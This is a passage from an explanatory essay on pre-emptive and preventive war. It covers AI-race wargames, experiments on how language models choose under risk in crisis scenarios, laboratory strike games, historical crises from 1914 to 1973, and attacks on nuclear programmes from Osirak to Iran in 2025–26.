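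In a typical race, the players split into an American and a Chinese bloc, with each country's companies siding with their own government. The losing bloc often uses military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. It acts much like the declining state in the commitment problem, which attacks because it expects to be at the other side's mercy later. Sometimes the two blocs reach the technology at the same moment and neither wins outright.

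Players rarely limit themselves to racing. Cyber-espionage is widespread, and the theft of AI models or the methods behind them is one of the most common events in the games. Some teams use force earlier, mostly over Taiwan. This can interrupt the supply of advanced chips, which slows AI progress but does not stop it. The companies tend to stress safety to governments but give it low priority internally.

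Agreements to slow down do happen, usually because governments impose them, but deception is common even after the players have signed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that since they began running the game, they have become much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI and have come to believe that a good outcome often requires rival states to guarantee each other's autonomy. Such guarantees make sense if the losing side attacks mainly because it fears being ruled by the winner.

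The findings come from a structured interview with the three people who had led most of the sessions, so "often" reflects their memory and judgement and shouldn't be converted into a probability of war. More importantly, the designers built the race into the game. Its rules assume that AI progress will stay rapid or accelerate and that radically transformative AI is within reach, so a team can't discover that the technology's value was exaggerated or that it is decades away. One stated purpose of the game is to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and players who came to explore those risks may be more willing to cause a catastrophe in the game.

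A team about to lose at the end of a session has no later rounds to protect, so it has little reason to avoid a desperate move. A real government would have to live in the country it had led into war. A game designer might reply that a state facing a superintelligent rival would also see no future for itself, but that assumption is in dispute and the game can't settle it.

The games are more useful for finding out what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. If teams' safety agreements repeatedly fail because nobody can check compliance, that is a good reason to work on ways to check it, whatever the true odds of a race are.

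### Language models as players

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested prospect theory on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by giving them such choices. He collected 2,550 decisions from five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered a safe option, a moderately risky one and a very risky one, all with the same expected value. For example, a model might choose between a certain gain of 0.5, a 50 percent chance of 1 and a 25 percent chance of 2.

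Payne wrote every scenario twice, once as an opportunity to gain something and once as a threat of losing it. His figures give these shares of decisions for one of the two riskier options:

| Scenario | Described as a loss | Described as a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Border dispute, in French | 75% | 60% |
| Disrupted trade route | 12% | 18% |
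| Last minutes of a championship match | 92% | 11% |
| Change of career | 12% | 57% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |

In the maritime crisis and the border dispute, a threatened loss made the models much less willing to negotiate, as prospect theory predicts. Instead of negotiating, they nearly always chose the middle option of matching the rival. In the English-language scenarios about states, they escalated only once in 720 decisions. The effect of a threatened loss disappeared in the trade dispute and reversed in the career scenario. It also disappeared when Payne gave two of the models only the numbers, without the stories.

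Payne concludes that the models picked up human habits of judgement from the language they learned, and that a military or sporting story triggers those habits but a commercial one does not. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, which is that the "loss" versions describe a more desperate situation. In the sporting scenario, the "gain" version has the teams level with two minutes left, while the "loss" version has the model's team trailing by 15 points. A coach who is 15 points behind will lose if he plays safe, so gambling is the sensible choice even when both options have the same expected value in points.

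A similar worry applies to experiments on people. Payne cites work by the psychologist David Mandel, who found that a famous framing effect largely disappears after accounting for how people interpret the numbers in the question. Someone who reads that a programme will save 200 people may think it means at least 200.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dangerous situations built around standard games. In one, the model decides for a defence minister whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or race a rival country to deploy them. Overall, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together in 61 percent of cases. The rate was 47 percent in prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent in stag hunts and 77 percent in games of chicken.

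A model that races in a prisoner's dilemma may just be serving the side it was asked to represent, so not every failure should be read as recklessness. A player that reasoned this way, and trusted its rival to see its own interests clearly, would race in prisoner's dilemmas and hold back in stag hunts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, holding back in 18 percent of the dilemmas and 85 percent of the stag hunts. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, holding back in 59 percent of the dilemmas and 31 percent of the stag hunts. Claude 4.5 Opus held back in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas, while Grok 4.1 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, did so in 2 percent.

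Such large differences between models given the same payoffs suggest that training matters a great deal. Cobben and colleagues also changed the rules of the games, for instance by adding a mediator, and the best of these changes improved the results by up to 31 percent. One weakness is that GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, also wrote the scenarios and judged which were good enough to keep. When two people sorted a sample of 30 scenarios by type of game, they agreed on 26.

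These experiments tested language models and provide very little evidence about how a president or a chief executive would behave. They would matter directly if governments began to rely on such models for advice in a crisis. Even then, one would have to test the model in use, because the results are so uneven and all the models here date from 2025 or earlier.

### From a few dollars to a real crisis

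Losing $9 in a laboratory game is very different from losing a city, but higher stakes can make a leader either more or less willing to strike first. She has more to fear from being struck, which should make her quicker to strike, but she also has more to lose if the strike fails. She would also be killing people, which none of the players had to consider.

The strike buttons were also unusually effective. In the simplest games, whoever pressed first gave up only a small part of her money and was completely safe afterwards. Few real leaders have had such a weapon. The games most closely resemble a standoff between two states whose forces can't survive a first strike, and are less relevant to states with missile submarines. The arms-race experiment included mutual destruction, and across its basic and hidden versions only two players seem to have deliberately struck a rival they could not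 safely beat.

So these studies do not show that states have a 19, 50 or 80 percent chance of attacking in a scare. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because similar people are playing for the same money. In one such comparison, players struck half the time when their partner also had a button, but almost never when the partner had none. Larger stakes or older players could easily change the size of that difference, but it is hard to see why they would reverse it.

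Politicians show framing effects too, so the use of student samples is less of a problem for those findings than it may seem. The results on strategy are harder to apply to leaders, who usually know their rivals and have staff who can check an alarm or open a private channel to the other side. Most of the students faced an anonymous partner, often for 30 or 60 seconds, and couldn't ask what the partner intended. People fought less when experimenters allowed messages or repeated meetings, so the shortest games probably exaggerate how easily fear leads to attack.

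## Historical crises in which rivals feared being attacked first

According to *Striking First*, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), he counted a war as pre-emptive if it began mainly because the attacker expected the other side to attack soon. If states struck out of fear as readily as the students in these games, there should have been many more such wars.

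Reiter argues that leaders know a crisis can create pressure to strike first, so they use diplomacy to avoid a war they don't want. *Striking First* adds that a state planning aggression usually hides its plans, so its victim seldom gets the chance to pre-empt.

Another reason may be that, as Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* points out, first-strike advantages are rarely larger than the losses from war, so they rarely rule out every deal in Fearon's bargaining model. But even a smaller advantage narrows the range of deals both sides would accept. Suppose two equal states would each lose 0.15 of the prize by fighting. Any split that gives each side at least 0.35 keeps the peace. If striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, each side needs at least 0.45. A modest misjudgement of the other side's strength could then cause a war, and Reiter would probably not count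 that war as pre-emptive. His count may therefore understate how much the fear of surprise attack contributes to war.

Other scholars dispute the count. Stephen Van Evera accepts that pre-emptive wars are few but thinks there have been more than three, and stresses how destructive they were. Scott Sagan's work on 1914 would shorten the list, because he puts more weight on the great powers' commitments to their allies than on pressure to strike first.

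Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found a much larger number than Reiter by counting both types together. He used existing databases that record which states wanted to change the status quo, and counted a war as pre-emptive or preventive if a state that was content with the status quo attacked one that wasn't. His best estimate is 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997, or about 23 wars. The databases don't record how imminent the threat was, so he couldn't separate the two types, and his figure is compatible with Reiter's. The method is also crude, because a state that wants to change the status quo may still attack out of fear.

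The attackers in these wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, which Lindley takes as a sign of desperation. In related work, he and Ryan Schildkraut found that states that started wars of any kind won 73 percent of them in the 1800s but only 33 percent after 1945. Lindley attributes the decline to miscalculation, which is probably part of the cause, but a state that expects to lose even more by waiting can sensibly fight at poor odds.

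### The July crisis of 1914

After the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in June 1914, Germany encouraged Austria-Hungary to go to war with Serbia. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. German planners thought they could defeat either France or Russia but would struggle against both at once. Russia needed longer to mobilise, so Germany planned to defeat France first and then move its army east.

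Under this plan, every day of Russian mobilisation weakened Germany's position. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on Russia two days later. France and Russia also had reasons to hurry, because nearly every army in Europe believed that attackers would overwhelm defenders. Evidence from the American Civil War and the Boer War already suggested that this belief was wrong, and the effect of barbed wire and machine guns soon confirmed it.

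German leaders also had a preventive motive. Russia had a huge population, its industry was growing, and its new railways would let it mobilise faster. Germany's only major ally, Austria-Hungary, was in decline. Many in Berlin thought a European war was inevitable and that Germany's chances would only get worse. This long-term fear helps explain why German leaders were willing to risk war that summer, and the mobilisation timetables help explain why the final decisions took only days.

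Historians disagree about which motive mattered more. Fritz Fischer, Dale Copeland and others think German leaders used the crisis as a pretext for a war they preferred to fight sooner rather than later. If so, the war was mainly preventive and Reiter's list falls to two. Richard Ned Lebow objects that a government thinking this way should have attacked Russia much earlier. Germany had a better opportunity in 1905, for example, when Russia was weak after losing to Japan. Lebow thinks domestic pressures and concern for Germany's reputation held its leaders back.

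Lebow's objection shows that the preventive motive wasn't enough by itself, but the motive may still have been strong. The crisis of 1914 gave German leaders an ally already committed to fighting and a chance to present the war as defensive, which would have reduced both obstacles he describes.

### Japan's decision in 1941

In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil in response to its expansion in Asia. Japanese leaders could give up much of that expansion to get the embargo lifted, keep negotiating while their reserves ran down, or seize the oil of South-East Asia. They chose to seize the oil, and attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to stop it from interfering.

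Japan's attack was not pre-emptive, because no American attack was imminent. Whether it was preventive is less clear. *Striking First* lists it among preventive wars between great powers, but elsewhere excludes it from defensive first strikes because Japan was protecting its own planned conquests. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a state can be losing ground because of its own aggression.

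Prospect theory may explain the gamble. If Japanese leaders measured their options against the empire they already had, withdrawal and a slow loss of fuel would both look like losses, and even a war at poor odds offered some chance of avoiding them. Levi and Whyte (1997) tested this idea in *A Cross-Cultural Exploration of the Reference Dependence of Crucial Group Decisions* by analysing transcripts of the leaders' deliberations before the attack, and reported results consistent with it.

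The transcripts are better evidence than memoirs because they date from before anyone knew how the war would end. But a leader who compared only future outcomes might also have chosen war if he thought Japan would soon be too short of oil to fight. And it is hard to tell whether talk of losses led the group to its decision or justified a course that some members already favoured.

Stress does not seem to have made Japan's leaders think much less carefully. *A Cognitive Analysis of Japan's 1941 Decision for War* compared statements from early and late in the crisis and found only weak evidence that their thinking had become simpler.

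A different explanation is that nobody was really in charge. Hatashin argues in *Japanese organisational decision making in 1941* (2012) that the leaders didn't really want war but failed to stop the movement towards it, partly because of problems in the chain of command. The historian Eri Hotta reaches a related conclusion in *Japan 1941*. According to Kingston's review of the book, *A High-Stakes Gamble*, the decision-making system was so complex that nobody felt responsible for starting the war. If that is right, it may be a mistake to look for a single reference point behind the decision.

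### Cuba in 1962

On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. Analysts expected the medium-range missiles, with a range of about 1,000 nautical miles, to be ready in a week, and missiles with more than twice that range to follow in December. Attacking the missiles would be much more dangerous once they were working.

President Kennedy and his advisers thought an unprovoked Soviet attack unlikely. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the Soviet missiles in Cuba did not change the balance much. An American strike would therefore have been preventive, although the construction schedule for the missile sites left only days to decide.

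By the end of the first day, most of the advisers had accepted that they would have to use force. They first considered a limited air strike on the missile sites and nearby air defences. But the military couldn't guarantee that the strike would destroy every missile, and the Soviet commander might fire any that survived. A larger air campaign carried the same uncertainty and a greater risk of a wider war. Only an invasion was sure to remove the missiles, but many Americans would die in it.

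Any attack on Cuba might also lead the Soviet Union to move against West Berlin, where its conventional forces had the advantage. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, quotes an intelligence assessment from the time that said Moscow was trying to portray Berlin as "a hostage for Cuba".

On 20 October the group narrowly chose a naval blockade. Many members doubted it would work, but it gave them time to negotiate, and they could still order a strike later. Eight days later Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet troops in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons, which would have made an invasion even more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers thought.

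*The origins and function of the reference point* (Whyte and Levi, 1994) uses the Cuban missile crisis to study how reference points affect group decisions. Kennedy's advisers may well have compared their options with a Cuba that had no missiles. Doing nothing would then have felt like a loss, which could explain why they risked nuclear war over weapons that barely changed the military balance.

Prospect theory's prediction is less clear for the choice between an air strike and a blockade. People facing losses tend to gamble, but both options were gambles. The strike looks like the bigger one, while the blockade was perhaps the only one that could remove the missiles without a fight. The theory could therefore explain either choice after the fact, even if we agree on the reference point.

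A deterrence theorist would say that Kennedy held back because the Soviet Union could retaliate. In *At the Brink of Nuclear War*, Kim and Martín (2021) examine the American decisions in terms of whether retaliation was feasible. They start from the dilemma that punishing a nuclear-armed opponent is usually too dangerous, but a threat nobody expects a state to carry out won't deter anyone. Both sides faced this dilemma in 1962. American superiority gave Khrushchev good reason to back down, but even after an American first strike, enough Soviet weapons would probably have survived to devastate the United States or its allies.

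The advisers' deliberations fit this explanation fairly well. They became less confident in a limited strike as they learned that it might leave some missiles intact, although their starting position was the same. Deterrence is less able to explain why they ruled out doing nothing. Prospect theory might explain this, but so might the approaching congressional elections and the advisers' fear that inaction would damage American credibility. Graham Allison's study of the crisis also examines the routines of the organisations involved.

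### Israel in 1967 and 1973

In May 1967 the Soviet Union falsely warned Egypt that Israel was massing troops to invade Syria. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, sent his chief of staff to check. The chief of staff reported that he had found nothing, but by then Egyptian forces were already moving into the Sinai Peninsula, next to Israel. Nasser then demanded the withdrawal of the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. He thought this made war more likely than not. Most historians believe he neither wanted nor planned a war, but Israel couldn't be sure, so each side's precautions alarmed the other, as in Schelling's model.

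Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, spent more than two weeks looking for a diplomatic solution. The United States proposed an international fleet to reopen the straits, but few countries would join, and the fleet would have done nothing about the Egyptian army. Israel could keep its reserves mobilised and wait, but mobilisation took many people away from their jobs and disrupted the economy. The military had a detailed plan to destroy Egypt's air force on the ground, and Eshkol himself thought the first five minutes would decide a war. On 5 June Israel attacked, and within a week it had captured the Sinai, the West Bank, the Gaza Strip and the Golan Heights.

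An essay from the Carnegie Council, an American institute that studies ethics in international affairs, calls Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt the only pre-emptive war that seems clearly right. But if Nasser wasn't planning to attack, Israel may have pre-empted an attack that would never have come. Even this standard example of pre-emption had other motives, since Israel's leaders also worried that if they let Nasser close the Straits of Tiran, Israel would lose its ability to deter its neighbours.

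In 1973, Israeli intelligence considered war unlikely until the night before it began. Around midnight on 5 October, a trusted Egyptian source warned that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to call up about 200,000 troops and bomb Syrian airfields and air defences. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed a first strike and wanted to call up only about 50,000. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved calling up between 100,000 and 120,000 troops but rejected a strike, saying, "If we strike first, we won't get help from anybody".

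| | June 1967 | October 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About three weeks | Less than a day |
| Evidence of an attack | Visible troop movements, but unclear intentions | Visible deployments and a warning from a trusted source |
| Planned first strike | Egypt's air force | Syria's airfields and air defences |
| Territory to absorb an attack | Very little | The Sinai and the Golan Heights |
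| Expected American reaction | Tacit acceptance | Loss of support |
| Decision | Strike first | Partial mobilisation without a strike |

Israel had better evidence of an attack in 1973, when it held back, than in 1967, when it struck, so the probability of being attacked can't explain the difference. But being attacked had become less dangerous for Israel, because the territory it captured in 1967 kept enemy armies further from its cities. Striking first had also become more politically damaging, because Washington wasn't convinced that an attack was coming and Israel would have had no way to prove it afterwards.

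By 1967, Israel had learned how much American support mattered. In 1956 it had attacked Egypt without telling Washington, which surprised the Eisenhower administration, and American pressure forced it to give up nearly all the territory it had won. In 1967, Israeli leaders spent weeks sounding out Washington and waited until they thought it would accept an attack. *A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass, 2015) covers both cases in a study of whether Israeli leaders alerted the United States before a strike.

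Dayan's personality doesn't explain the change either. He was defence minister in both crises, and he pushed for an attack in 1967 but opposed one in 1973.

Waiting still hurt Israel, which probably suffered more casualties and fought a longer war than it would have if it had struck first, although it isn't clear that bombing Syria that morning would have changed the course of the war. Meir's government fell the following spring, mainly because of public anger at the failure to see the attack coming. But Israel kept American support, which it needed during the war and in the negotiations that followed.

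### Crises that did not become wars

Reiter counted three pre-emptive wars since 1815, but estimating how often a crisis leads to one also requires knowing how many crises put leaders under serious pressure to strike first. If there had been six such crises, half of them would have led to pre-emptive war. If there had been 300, the figure would be 1 percent.

Lindley notes that the main database of international disputes contains about 2,300 cases in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Only 79 major wars began in the same period, so most disputes stop well short of war. But he knew of no database that recorded how each dispute escalated, which we would need to identify the disputes in which leaders feared an imminent attack.

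Governments also prevent some crises, and lists of crises leave these out. A state that puts its missiles on submarines, for example, may avoid a scare that would have tempted it or its rival to strike. Fear can also lead a state to race instead of attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 report for the Pentagon, describes the American project to build the atomic bomb as a pre-emptive race against a supposed German project. Pre-emptive wars may therefore be rare partly because governments take the danger seriously, so Reiter's count does not show that they can stop worrying about it.

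Four of the 12 cases in *Striking First* concern decisions not to attack. But the study chose its cases for their relevance to American policy, and it warns against using them to estimate how often states strike first. Historians are also unlikely to notice a decision not to attack unless the government seriously considered attacking.

Much of the evidence about motives also comes from people with reputations to protect. Accounts of the Cuban crisis draw on the memoirs of Khrushchev and of President Kennedy's brother Robert, both published years later. Leaders who started a war have reason to say they feared an attack, and those who avoided war may exaggerate how close it came. Records made at the time, such as the Japanese transcripts and Kennedy's secret tape recordings, are more reliable, though even in private meetings people choose their words to persuade their colleagues.

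The finding that pre-emptive wars are rare holds despite these problems. Even if Van Evera is right and we add several wars to Reiter's three, pre-emptive wars would still be a small share of the 79 in Lindley's data. The evidence that allies' expected reactions matter is also strong, because Israeli leaders discussed them before both decisions and the same defence minister changed his position as the political situation changed. The evidence that leaders gamble because they compare their situation with a better past is weaker. Leaders' actions in both 1941 and 1962 are consistent with prospect theory, but leaders who thought only about the future might have acted the same way.

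## Attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes, considered and carried out

In most of these crises, leaders thought an attack might come within days or weeks, whereas a state watching a rival build its first nuclear weapon may have years to decide. But the chance to attack at low risk ends once the rival has a working bomb, and the rival can't credibly promise not to use its new strength. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear weapons programmes with the start of military conflicts across many countries. Their results supported the idea that rivals have reason to settle old disputes by force before a programme is finished.

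Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen between 1941 and 2007 on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, most of them during wars that had started for other reasons. He also describes about ten occasions when a government seriously considered an attack but held back.

### Restraint towards the Soviet Union, China and others

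The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and for several years afterwards the United States had far more bombs and better ways to deliver them. Fuhrmann mentions that some influential Americans called for a preventive strike in the 1950s. President Truman's advisers had already argued against one in NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper. They thought atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, that its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Eisenhower's 1953 letter to Dulles shows that the idea had not disappeared, but a strike became less attractive as the Soviet Union gained the means to hit American cities.

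American officials also seriously considered attacking China's programme. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said this had been only talk.

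Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that US officials began contingency plans for air attacks on China's nuclear programme, and that in 1963 the CIA and the Pentagon looked at a commando raid from Taiwan. The National Security Archive (2001), a research institute in Washington, published many of these documents, including a study by the Joint Chiefs of Staff with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear strikes on Chinese weapons facilities.

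Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, wanted to act with the Soviet Union. Kennedy raised the subject with Khrushchev in 1961, and Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador in 1963 and again in 1964, but the Soviets weren't interested. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what a Chinese bomb would change and concluded that it would neither seriously threaten American interests nor upset the balance of power in East Asia. A strike might miss part of the programme, China could rebuild whatever it lost, and the political damage would be heavy and lasting.

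In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone on China's nuclear facilities. Johnson was also campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October.

Robert Johnson's doubts about a strike were well founded. American analysts had assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, but it used uranium, and they had misjudged China's progress on the plant that enriched it. A strike based on their assumptions might have left the most important plant standing.

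Johnson's view of the danger was more controversial. George Rathjens, who worked for a presidential committee on nuclear proliferation, argued in December 1964 that even a small Chinese arsenal could do enormous damage. He also thought that destroying the facilities could help stop the bomb from spreading. Johnson had accepted that a successful strike would reduce India's incentive to build a bomb, and India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Restraint therefore probably gave India more reason to build one, although China has never used a nuclear weapon and an attack could have started a war.

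In the 1980s, Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in a joint operation with Israel, but India dropped it at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites. In 1994 the United States considered striking North Korea. William Perry, the US defence secretary at the time, later said that officials had been ready to risk war. But they also thought a strike would lead to unacceptable military losses, and a deal called the Agreed Framework ended the crisis for a few years.

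### Osirak, 1981

In the late 1970s, Israel feared that Iraq would use a research reactor it was buying from France to make plutonium for a bomb. Israeli agents damaged the reactor cores in a French factory in 1979, and Iranian jets slightly damaged the site in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes, before it started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

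Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid on Osiraq, Iraq would have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. Ehud Barak, one of his successors, later said the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that it caused no substantial delay.

They disagree partly because estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have produced vary enormously. A bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, even with a sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

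| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a scholar who defends the raid | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |

All these figures depend on nobody stopping Iraq, which Reiter thinks unlikely. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraqi workers would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. France also supplied the fuel and would probably have cut it off.

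After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979. Jafar eventually ran a secret programme that switched from plutonium to enriched uranium and grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was gone while the new work went on elsewhere. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, and plans to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994.

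Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further than Reiter and argues that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before. She drew on material that became available only after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. That material showed a drifting programme with inconsistent political support for a weapons option. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, her policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, she says Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need to run a more suitable reactor later.

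Reiter, by contrast, says that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Reiter's source is the former Iraqi scientist Khidhir Hamza, whom Saddam's son-in-law called a "professional liar", so Braut-Hegghammer's account of those years is probably more reliable. But Saddam had said publicly in 1975 that buying the French reactors was the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Before the raid, he seems to have wanted a bomb but not yet organised a serious effort to build one.

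Braut-Hegghammer also accepts that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Tamsett thinks this is why Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists still hadn't solved basic problems of weapon design, which would have delayed a plutonium bomb too.

The time it takes to rebuild is therefore a poor measure of how long an attack delays a programme. Suppose a half-hearted programme is 15 years from a bomb and an attack destroys five years of work. At the old pace, the programme would now need 20 years. If the attack leads the government to double its effort, the programme will need only 10 years, five fewer than before the attack.

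It's hard to say whether this happened in Iraq. The long war with Iran gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, so the raid may explain only part of the programme's growth. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme before anyone could see when it would have succeeded.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The strike heavily damaged the reactor, which had never operated. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy, but that bombing a country without warning would cause "severe blowback".

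When Israel acted, few leaders criticised it. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to stop inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate.

Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, later wrote that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme after these raids. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls this misleading because of what Iraq did in the 1980s. The claim holds up better for Syria, but the civil war that began there in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult anyway, so we can't tell how much of the delay the raid caused.

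### The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked the enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built it, but neither government has officially said so.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to about two years. Even two years is modest, and by 2013 Iran had about twice as many centrifuges installed.

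The worm provoked a milder reaction than the air strikes. Nobody died, the Iranian government couldn't prove who was responsible, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, continued to visit Natanz. Outsiders could therefore see how quickly Iran recovered.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the war, which lasted 12 days. The main nuclear targets were the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the complex at Isfahan. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. With further enrichment, this would be enough for as many as ten bombs, though Iran said it did not want nuclear weapons.

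President Trump claimed that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon itself said in July that it was one to two years. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding large enrichment plants could take years, but making one bomb could take much less time if the enriched uranium and some centrifuges survived.

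Inspectors haven't been able to find out which is closer to the truth. Before the strikes they visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation, then agreed in September 2025 to let inspectors into sites the bombing had not damaged. Iran stopped implementing that agreement after European governments brought back UN sanctions, the Associated Press reported in Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

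The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* in Financial Express, they named destroying the nuclear programme as a key objective. They evidently did not think the first campaign had solved the problem for long. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks on limiting the programme never really started.

In mid-November 2026, the IAEA reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. It didn't know the location of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent or of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material. According to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el regreso de inspectores* (2026), it also couldn't tell how many centrifuges Iran had or whether enrichment had stopped. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, had said in June that most people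 thought the 60 percent stockpile was still near Isfahan, but that was only an impression.

Iran has an enrichment plant that the IAEA has never inspected. Iran told the agency about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026) writes in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access to nuclear sites* that diplomats suspect the plant is in the tunnels under Isfahan, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed this.

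Iran's position has also hardened. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) quotes a senior security official, Mohsen Rezaei, as saying that Iran would not send even a particle of enriched material abroad. Russia had offered to take the material to make a deal with Washington easier. Iran says it needs the uranium for nuclear-powered ships and submarines.

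Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and accuses Washington and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes. This resembles the exception in Debs and Monteiro's argument, where even a state that isn't arming may avoid inspectors because they could reveal where to bomb. Iran's argument doesn't show that it isn't arming, since a state secretly building a bomb would say the same thing.

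There is still no reliable estimate of how long the two campaigns delayed the programme. They hit the known plants, but outsiders now know much less about the rest of the programme than they did before June 2025.

### What predicts an attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. It finds that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the country building the bomb was highly authoritarian, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests.

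They estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, and other researchers later reproduced this result from the original data. If the model was a logit, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, a one-unit increase in violent conflict multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 17. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 2 to more than 120. Attacks are so rare that the risk may remain small even after a large relative increase. If the chance in a given year were 0.1 percent, multiplying the odds by 17 would raise it to about 1.7 percent.

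*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), an earlier working-paper version of the study, found no support for the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. States seemed willing to risk both if they thought the other side's bomb was dangerous enough.

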